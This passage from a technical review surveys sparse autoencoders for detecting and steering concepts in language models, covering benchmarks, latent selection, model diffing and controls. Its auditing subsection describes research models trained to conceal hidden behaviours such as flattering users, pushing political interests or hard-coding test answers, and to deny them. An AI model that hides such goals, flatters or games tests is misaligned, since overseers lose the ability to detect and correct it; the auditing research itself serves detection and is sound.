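or 0 if any of the three is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen give some examples. With a latent for alcohol switched on, the model answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir", followed by a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5. With a latent for China, the model responded to a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, although its ordinary average would have been 1.

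The harmonic mean suits steering because a steering factor that is too low leaves the concept out and one that is too high ruins the response. For every method that Wu and colleagues tested, a higher factor made responses less relevant to the instruction. They therefore tried 14 factors for each concept on five instructions and measured the best one on five others. Choosing the factor this way requires no labelled examples, but the judge must be given the name of the concept. The judge can also be wrong. Steering with a latent for ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

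### Good detectors that steer badly

The table shows the average scores in AxBench over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Mean steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its written label | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

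For the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's instruction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small matrices that modify the model's weights, using responses that contain the concept. ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer the concept, was the only direction-based method to come close to finetuning.

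The probe's low score fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing directions, because adding a reading direction also adds the parts that only cancel noise. The difference in means, computed from the same labelled examples, steered more than twice as well as the probe. But supervision alone doesn't make a direction good for steering, since a vector that Wu and colleagues trained to make the example responses more probable scored lowest, at 0.026.

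Choosing latents with labelled examples also failed to improve steering. It had greatly improved detection, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with groups of latents. It compared statistical ways of ranking latents on three tasks, and none of them gave steadily better steering as more top-ranked latents were used. Past a certain point, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

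The gap between latents and the difference in means is smaller than the averages make it look. The difference in means beat the label-chosen latent on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Most of its lead came from the earlier layer of each model. It scored 0.297 against the latent's 0.177 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but only 0.158 against 0.140 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract properties.

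### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A latent may respond to a concept in the text that a model reads without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two roles separately. They start by passing a latent's writing direction straight through the model's final output step and listing the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. They then compute

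P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

with and without the amplification, and take the difference.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Low and medium doses have no visible effect, and a high dose makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right dose, the model continues "She saw" with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". In the two Gemma models, latents in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores, and those in the last third tend to have high output scores.

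Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents, measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

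Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods. But part of the rise occurred before any filtering, perhaps because they used different instructions and a different judge. That part was three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31, and a bit over a quarter of the rise from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering raised the score by 21% at layer 31 and 86% at layer 20. The comparison with ReFT-r1 is also uncertain, since nobody rescored its responses under the new conditions.

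The output score uses no labelled examples of the concept, so the improvement at layer 20 is good evidence that labels aren't always necessary for steering. The result is less helpful to someone with a given concept, because a concept drops out of the average when its latent fails the threshold, whereas the average for ReFT-r1 covers all 500 concepts. An analyst whose only matching latent fails learns not to use it but doesn't get a replacement. This may happen often, since a threshold of 0.01, ten times more lenient than the one in the table, excluded about 60% of latents in a random sample from all layers.

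The output score also measures whether a latent promotes the tokens on its own list, and those tokens may not express the analyst's concept. Arad and colleagues found a latent whose list began with "contact" but that made the model write "lenses" over and over. Its output score was fairly high because "lenses" was further down the same list. A concept such as harmful intent may have no characteristic tokens, since a harmful request can consist entirely of ordinary words.

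### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable latents also steer better. If so, an analyst could choose a dictionary by its labelling scores. They compared 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how accurately a language model could predict, from a latent's description, whether the latent would be active on a text. They measured steering with the AxBench scores, using 100 latents per autoencoder.

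They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which scores each pair of autoencoders +1 if the more interpretable one also steers better and −1 if it steers worse, then averages the scores. The average was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token. At about 520, τ was −0.22, which is not clearly different from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found little difference in steering between sparser and denser dictionaries.

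Wang and colleagues also tried a new way of choosing latents. They amplified each latent and measured how much the average log probability of the most likely next tokens rose or fell. A large change means the latent strongly affects what the model writes, though not necessarily in the desired way.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
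| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in log probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These results support Arad and colleagues in that both ways of choosing latents by their effect beat using all of them. The size of the additional gain over the output score is less certain. Wang and colleagues give an average improvement of 52.5%, but the means in the table imply 13–41%. They also sorted latents into tiers by the size of the change, tested the tiers for steering, and kept the best one for each autoencoder, so some of the gain may come from choosing latents after seeing how well they steer.

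After this selection, Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering (τ = −0.07). They conclude that interpretability does not help identify the most effective latents. That conclusion is too strong, because an autoencoder that steers badly at first can more easily achieve a large percentage gain, and the less interpretable ones tended to steer worse at first. The τ could therefore be close to zero even if interpretable latents still steered better after selection.

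### Starting from labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen get their best results by using labelled data to choose both the concepts to steer and the latents to use. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They treated a latent as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best pairs.

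With the tags of several forums, the chosen latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. But 100 random latents with their published labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench. The same procedure didn't work on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of dictionaries.

This result required far more labelled data than the 144 examples per concept in AxBench. Each tag has at least 50 positive posts, and the rest of the forum supplies the negatives. No new labelling was needed because users had already written the tags, but a company's definition of harmful intent is unlikely to exist as a tag on a public forum.

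The procedure also keeps only the concepts that have a well-matched latent, which someone with a given concept can't do. This may explain why matching latents to labels worked here but not in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 fixed concepts. The LoRA score also comes from those 500 concepts, and the forum tags may be easier. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the published labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because on the concept part of the score alone, the chosen latents nearly caught up with prompting, while latents with published labels remained well behind.

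Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference, so a close match with labelled text may be enough to find latents that steer, at least when the analyst can discard most of the concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in deployed products. If amplifying a latent makes a model write about baseball, that is better evidence for the label "baseball" than a list of texts that activate the latent.

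### One latent against an activation difference

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) uses the same pairs of prompts to choose a latent and to compute a difference in means. Each pair contains a maths problem alone and the same problem after eight worked examples with step-by-step solutions. Xie computes the difference in means directly from the activations on these pairs. To choose a latent, Xie lists the most active latents at the last token of each version, removes those common to both lists, and takes the one that appears most often with the worked examples. This step uses half of each maths dataset. The problems don't need individual labels, but the pairs serve as labels because each shows the model with and without the desired behaviour.

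A constant dose made the model repeat words such as "Since". Xie therefore reduces the dose as the response gets longer:

dose at step t = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ, counting from t = 0.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the dose is 400 for the first token, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, where an answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the response. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school maths problems.

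| Method | GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | SVAMP, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Difference in means | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One latent | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| One added word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The latent beat the difference in means in most of the comparisons, but adding a single word to the prompt worked nearly as well as the latent. A single word can also have a similar effect to the difference in means, since the larger model solved 58.2% of the GSM8K problems when its answer started with "First". Steering with either direction seems to get the model to begin a worked solution, which it could already produce, so the results are weak evidence that either direction represents mathematical reasoning.

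Results for format instructions varied by instruction. With the difference in means, the model produced valid JSON, a data format, 97.6% of the time without being asked, compared with 43.9% for the latent and 67.1% for adding the word "JSON". For writing in capital letters, a latent did better, with 81.6% against 65.5%. Its published label refers to rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search for "capital letters" would have missed it. For instructions to include a particular word, no latent could be selected because the most active ones were nearly the same with and without the instruction.

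### Editing one property without changing the others

AxBench scores don't show whether steering also changed other concepts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested this on a task for which earlier research had identified the information the model uses. In this task, GPT-2 Small should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". That information is the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

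Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each property. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" is

u = (average activation when the recipient is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts).

The overall average plus the three vectors for a prompt approximates its activation. To change the recipient from Mary to Alex, the analyst subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alex's. If no linear classifier can detect a property in the activations, its vectors shrink to zero as the data grow, so the method doesn't invent directions for it. They put supervised dictionaries and autoencoders through three tests:

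- **Approximation.** They replaced the activations with their reconstructions, to see whether the model could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructed part and left only the average and the reconstruction error, to see whether the model then failed.
- **Control.** They changed a few directions to switch one property to another value, whatever those directions seemed to mean, and compared the effect with the intended change.
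- **Interpretation.** They described the latents in terms of the known properties and checked whether editing those with relevant descriptions had the expected effect.

The measure of success was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigns to the right name and the wrong one. Without any intervention, it averages about 3.3, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 27 times as probable as the wrong one.

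Supervised dictionaries did well on all three tests. An early version of the paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), found that autoencoders had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than supervised dictionaries. The 2025 version added newer designs, some of which edited the properties about as well as the supervised dictionaries. This is the strongest result for precise editing with latents, because supervised dictionaries are hard to match and the test doesn't depend on how anyone labels the latents.

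However, it applies only to autoencoders trained on prompts from this one task. Collecting thousands of sentences that differ only in names and word order already focuses the dictionary on those properties, and choosing which latents to edit requires prompts whose names are known. Even then, the autoencoders tended to miss a property that affected the model if another property had slightly larger activations, and they split some yes-or-no properties into many latents that were harder to interpret. The supervised approach works well only with the right set of properties, and finding them for a new task can take considerable research.

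*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested general-purpose dictionaries on a wider range of tasks. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Paris is on the continent of". The experiment copies part of the activation for another city into the run for Paris. If that part represents only the continent, the model should give the other city's continent but still give Paris's country and language.

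Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to copy. Distributed alignment search learns a set of directions to copy. For neurons, principal components and autoencoder latents, they trained a mask that selects which ones to copy. The simplest baseline copies the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Gemma-2-2B that had the predicted result, averaged over layers.

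| Property | Learned directions | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Whether an addition carries a one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

Neurons scored higher than latents on every property for which Mueller and colleagues tested both, in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. In the best single layer, latents were sometimes level or slightly ahead. The masks for neurons and latents, like the learned directions, were trained to maximise the same measure as the test, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge is an advantage for learned directions. The masks also used the same pairs of inputs as supervision. Using latents therefore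 saved no labelled data, and it gave less precise edits than using the neurons that the autoencoder is supposed to improve on.

The benchmark doesn't contradict the result by Makelov and colleagues. It includes the task with Mary and John, but Mueller and colleagues didn't test latents on that task. On other tasks, they used public dictionaries trained on general text. An autoencoder trained on one task may be better at editing that task's properties than one trained on general text.

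None of the methods did well on the carry in addition. For 17 + 25, replacing the carry variable with its value from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32, but in Gemma-2-2B the expected answer appeared no more often than chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, learned directions reached 54% and latents 38%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that methods with nonlinear steps located variables substantially better than earlier methods had. Those gains suggest that some properties are hard to edit with any set of linear directions, whether the directions come from labels or from an autoencoder.

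## What unsupervised discovery can establish, and how it is checked

The experiments on detection and steering usually started with a concept someone had already named. In *Position*, the conference version of their case for using autoencoders on unknown concepts, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains the best-known negative results. The positive results they cite come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on a headline.

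Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't name it in advance as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

An unreliable latent is less of a problem in discovery than in detection. Suppose a latent is active on only half of the headlines about protests. A filter that relied on it would miss the other half. But the active half may be enough for a reader to recognize protests as the common topic. People or a language model can then label every headline for that concept, and the rest of the analysis can use those labels instead of the latent.

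### A discovered concept becomes a given one

Once "protests" has a name, it is a given concept. It needs a definition and labelled examples, and a linear probe trained on those examples will usually detect it better than the latent that suggested it. Discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones are therefore two stages of an analysis, and most projects need both.

Analysts can also use labels before anyone has named a concept. In the headline task, the analyst chooses latents using a measure of how many people clicked on each headline. Nobody has labelled the headlines for protests, so that concept is still a discovery, but only the training of the dictionary is unsupervised.

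Some results don't fit a simple split in which autoencoders work for discovery but not for known concepts. Rakuten's detector succeeded on a known concept, personal data, and Peng and colleagues list the steering results of Arad and colleagues among the encouraging ones for known concepts. They also mention the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. A company that has to block harmful requests might well share that view. In discovery, simpler methods have matched or beaten autoencoders on several tasks.

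### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

Movva and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the headline example. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole text, and run it through a sparse autoencoder.
2. Use a statistical model to select the latents that best predict the outcome. One option is the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.
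3. Have a language model label each selected latent by comparing texts that activate it with texts that don't.

The label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". Movva and colleagues studied headlines and also speeches in the US Congress, where the outcome was the speaker's party. They compared the method with prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, counts of short word sequences, and the same pipeline without the autoencoder, which selected entries of the embedding directly. According to Peng and colleagues, the autoencoder gave more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is a lead author of both papers, so this is not an outside assessment. The pipeline without the autoencoder is the most informative baseline because it differs from the full pipeline only in not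 using a dictionary.

The hypothesis can still be a much weaker predictor than the latent that suggested it. Suppose a latent is active on 100 headlines, which average 12 clicks per thousand views, while all other headlines average 10. The language model describes the latent as "protests", but that label also fits 300 headlines on which the latent is inactive. The 400 protest headlines then average (100 × 12 + 300 × 10)/400 = 10.5 clicks, which is 0.5 above the baseline of 10, compared with 2 for the latent. The latent may respond to something narrower, such as riots. Labelling all the headlines for protests would reveal this smaller advantage.

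Searching a large dictionary also produces chance findings. If none of 10,000 latents has any real connection with clicks, about 500 will pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the analyst keeps 20 of those and tests them on new headlines, about one will pass again. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing hypotheses at the same large scale as the method generates them. It treats a dictionary trained on an outside collection of texts as a list of hypotheses fixed before anyone looked at the data. The analyst then knows how many hypotheses there are and can correct for that number.

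Even a correlation that holds in new data may have another explanation. The dictionary for Congress has a latent for North Dakota, which would predict a speaker's party if most of the state's members were in the same party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* points out that the selection step works with any statistical model, so an analyst can include other variables, such as the speaker's state, and keep only latents that improve the prediction.

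Movva and colleagues also applied this approach to people's choices of the better of two responses, which developers use to train chat models. Peng and colleagues report that toxic responses won unusually often, and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won unusually rarely. Toxicity is a standard concept with many detectors, so the discovery was that people in this data preferred it.

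### Steps inside a language model

Labelling texts can settle a claim about headlines, but a claim about how a network produces its answer also needs evidence from inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for it with transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders that use the activations at one layer to reconstruct the output of a later one. Peng and colleagues count transcoders and sparse autoencoders as the same kind of tool and describe two of the cases from that study.

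In one example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "starving rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were both active. This suggests that the model had already chosen the final word and then wrote a line leading up to it. The conclusion depends on the second latent being specific to "rabbit", because a latent for animals in general could be active for many reasons unrelated to the rhyme.

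The "rabbit" latent could also have been active because the first line mentions a carrot. An intervention can help to rule this out, because if the model uses the latent to plan, changing it should change how the second line ends. Lindsey and colleagues' intervention experiments supported the planning explanation. Someone who already suspected planning could have trained a probe to predict the last word of the second line from activations at the end of the first, but researchers could get the idea from the latents without suspecting it beforehand.

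In the other case, the model added 36 and 59. One active latent represented a final digit of 5, and another represented sums of a number near 40 and a number near 50. Together they gave 95. Children learn a different method at school, adding the digits and carrying a one. Mueller and colleagues had tested Gemma-2-2B for a carry variable, and none of their methods could edit it successfully. The experiments used different models, so the addition result doesn't explain that failure. But a researcher who starts with a given concept can easily pick one that the network doesn't use.

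Both cases are individual examples, so they don't show how often this kind of analysis gives a clear answer.

### Faults in labelled data

Latents can also reveal flaws in a data set. While preparing the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best appeared to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes.

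Smith and colleagues doubt that linear probes alone would have revealed the problem to them. But they acknowledge that Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. This also exposed the giveaway punctuation in the ChatGPT data. A dictionary is still convenient because the fault is in the texts, so an analyst can look for it with a public dictionary for a small model even if the final detector will run on a larger one.

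Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent for grammatical correctness in CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labelled as acceptable or not. According to Smith and colleagues, this one latent was about as accurate as the labels, because so many of the labels were wrong.

Comparing such a latent with the labels helps to find wrong labels. Suppose the labels are wrong on 10% of sentences, the latent is wrong on 10%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The latent and the labels then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sentences. In the remaining 18%, the label is wrong half the time, so rechecking only those sentences finds five times as many wrong labels per sentence as rechecking a random sample. Any detector whose errors are independent of the labels' errors would also work, including a language model that reads the sentences.

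### Differences between models and hidden behaviours

Developers who release a new version of a model may want to know how its behaviour has changed without guessing what to test. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, describes a way to do this with latents. The analyst runs a separate language model on both versions' responses and looks for latents that are active much more often on one version's responses. In one comparison, the method showed that Grok-4 asked users for additional context more often than GPT-5 did.

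Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a version of this method with one that needs no autoencoder. In the simpler method, a language model describes the differences between each pair of responses, and a program groups similar descriptions into hypotheses. Both methods looked for differences on 1,000 real user prompts. A language model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

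frequency = share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies to one model more than the other

accuracy = share of those prompts on which it names the right model

A single number combining how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right would hide an important difference. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right on those gives a net difference of 10 points. One that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time also gives 10 points (55 − 45), although it is little help in predicting any particular response.

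The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments:

- In a Qwen model that developers had trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. Only the simpler method noticed that responses had become much shorter, at 68 tokens on average compared with 496.
- In a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female, neither method found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later established that the model never stated it in response to these prompts.
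- In two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of responses compared with 0.7%. The simpler method described the change as a use of tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described it as more vertical bars and hyphens.

Kempf and colleagues suggest using latents for details such as formatting and the simpler method for broader changes in behaviour. The Gemma result reflects a limitation in how they used both methods, which they applied only to the model's responses. Examining the model's own activations might have revealed the assumption.

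Auditing is a harder version of this task, in which the investigator looks for behaviour that the model conceals. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Smith and colleagues mention that work as a reason for optimism about using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned each target and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, with 16 attempts at each target with each tool.

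The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In all three, another language model wrote many varied prompts, and the investigator saw how the target completed them. The autoencoder tool helped little with any type of target. It ran 50 fixed prompts through the target, listed the labels of the most active latents at each token, and filtered out labels that concerned only syntax or didn't fit a common theme.

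Latents did help in one case. The target was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about particular laws, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With latents, whose labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16, but the two best prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, the target wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers. One latent represented the input and output formats of programming competitions, a useful clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the behaviour.

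The benchmark may underestimate what latents can do. The dictionary was built for the original Llama, so it may have lacked latents for behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues added later. The investigator also couldn't choose the prompts for the autoencoder tool, and a more capable investigator model might follow up the clues better. But Sheshadri and colleagues had refined the filtering on 12 of the targets, so a complete lack of tuning doesn't explain the poor result.

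### Dictionaries with random parts

A latent may look meaningful even if training did little to produce it. Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiment with artificial features showed that a good reconstruction can miss most of them, also tested this on Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 latents and three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the writing directions keep their random starting values.
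- In the soft-frozen decoder, each writing direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the reading directions keep their random starting values, so training can change only the thresholds and the writing directions.

To measure interpretability, a language model predicted from a latent's label whether the latent would be active on a text. Its accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.87 for the best restricted version, while guessing would give 0.5. Even in the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The table shows other results for one design, BatchTopK, at layer 12.

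| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random versions of a sparse autoencoder match the ordinary trained one, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the two random scores come from different versions, because the comparison takes the best one for each measure. No single random version matches the ordinary autoencoder on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on editing.

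The editing scores also need a different baseline, about 0.5. The test tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, and averages how often that fact changes with how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 because it would never change the chosen fact and would nearly always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. At layer 19, even the ordinary autoencoder scored only 0.51, so its near tie with the random versions there means little.

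The soft-frozen decoder matched the ordinary one on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. The direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially orthogonal to it, which is very high in 2,304 dimensions. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces that to about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, which is still far above 0.5.

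The probing results are harder to dismiss, because with a single latent the frozen decoder kept 87% of the ordinary autoencoder's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

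Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, randomised the network instead of the autoencoder and also found interpretable-looking latents, although the transformers had learned nothing about language. Those latents presumably reflect regularities in the text itself, such as which words occur.

These controls matter much more for discoveries about a network than for discoveries about data. If a latent from a random dictionary leads an analyst to notice that headlines about protests get more clicks, the idea's origin doesn't matter, because it can be tested on new headlines. The claim that a language model plans its rhymes is about the network, so it needs more support than a convincing label for the "rabbit" latent.

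### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The rate at which latents recur across training runs varies between dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found a 30% recurrence rate when they retrained an autoencoder with a different seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if its writing direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in that run. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

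The rate depends heavily on the training settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Stability also rose with the amount of training data when 64 or 128 latents were active.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are generally less important than stable ones. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones. Their labels also tend to describe spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appears in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones.

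Unstable latents have different individual directions in each run, but together they span much the same part of activation space, as in the earlier example of harmful intent and formality, so they are not simply noise. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the part they span has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two regions of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Still, a latent's disappearance in a second run doesn't show that the network lacks the concept, because the second dictionary may represent it with a combination of other latents.

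Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* builds on the slower search that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used in place of an encoder, and corrects the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. It also adds a penalty that discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions. The method's directions were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six other designs, and its latent values were 35.9% more consistent.

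With artificial activations, *Beyond SAEs* also found that methods with more consistent directions recovered more of the true directions (a correlation of 0.90). This is a good reason to prefer consistent dictionaries, but consistency alone proves little, because PCA is also consistent and can still miss a given concept.

### From a latent to evidence

Suppose an analyst searches a set of harmful requests and finds a latent that seems to respond to those presented as fiction. The next step depends on whether the analyst wants to make a claim about the requests or about the model.

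**Held-out labels** can settle a claim about the requests, such as that fictional framing has become more common. The analyst writes a definition of fictional framing and has people label new prompts without seeing the latent's values. The new prompts should include hard negatives, such as real requests for help with a crime novel. The analyst can then use the labels to measure how well the latent detects fictional framing, and also to count fictional framing directly, without the latent.

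Testing the claim that the model refuses such requests less often because it represents them as fiction also requires an **intervention**. The analyst changes the latent and measures how the number of refusals changes. The analyst then changes randomly chosen latents that are active about as often, by the same amount, to see how much of the effect any disturbance would cause. Since the concept now has labels, the analyst can also compute a difference in means and test whether it has the same effect as the latent.

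**Random baselines** should repeat the whole search, not just its last step. The analyst can estimate how many discoveries chance alone produces by shuffling the record of which requests the model refused, selecting latents again and counting how many pass the same test. The analyst can check whether training the dictionary mattered by running the search on a dictionary with frozen random directions. If the best latent from that dictionary separates new prompts as well as the original latent does, the concept may still be real and useful, but the original latent is no longer good evidence that the network has a specific feature for it.

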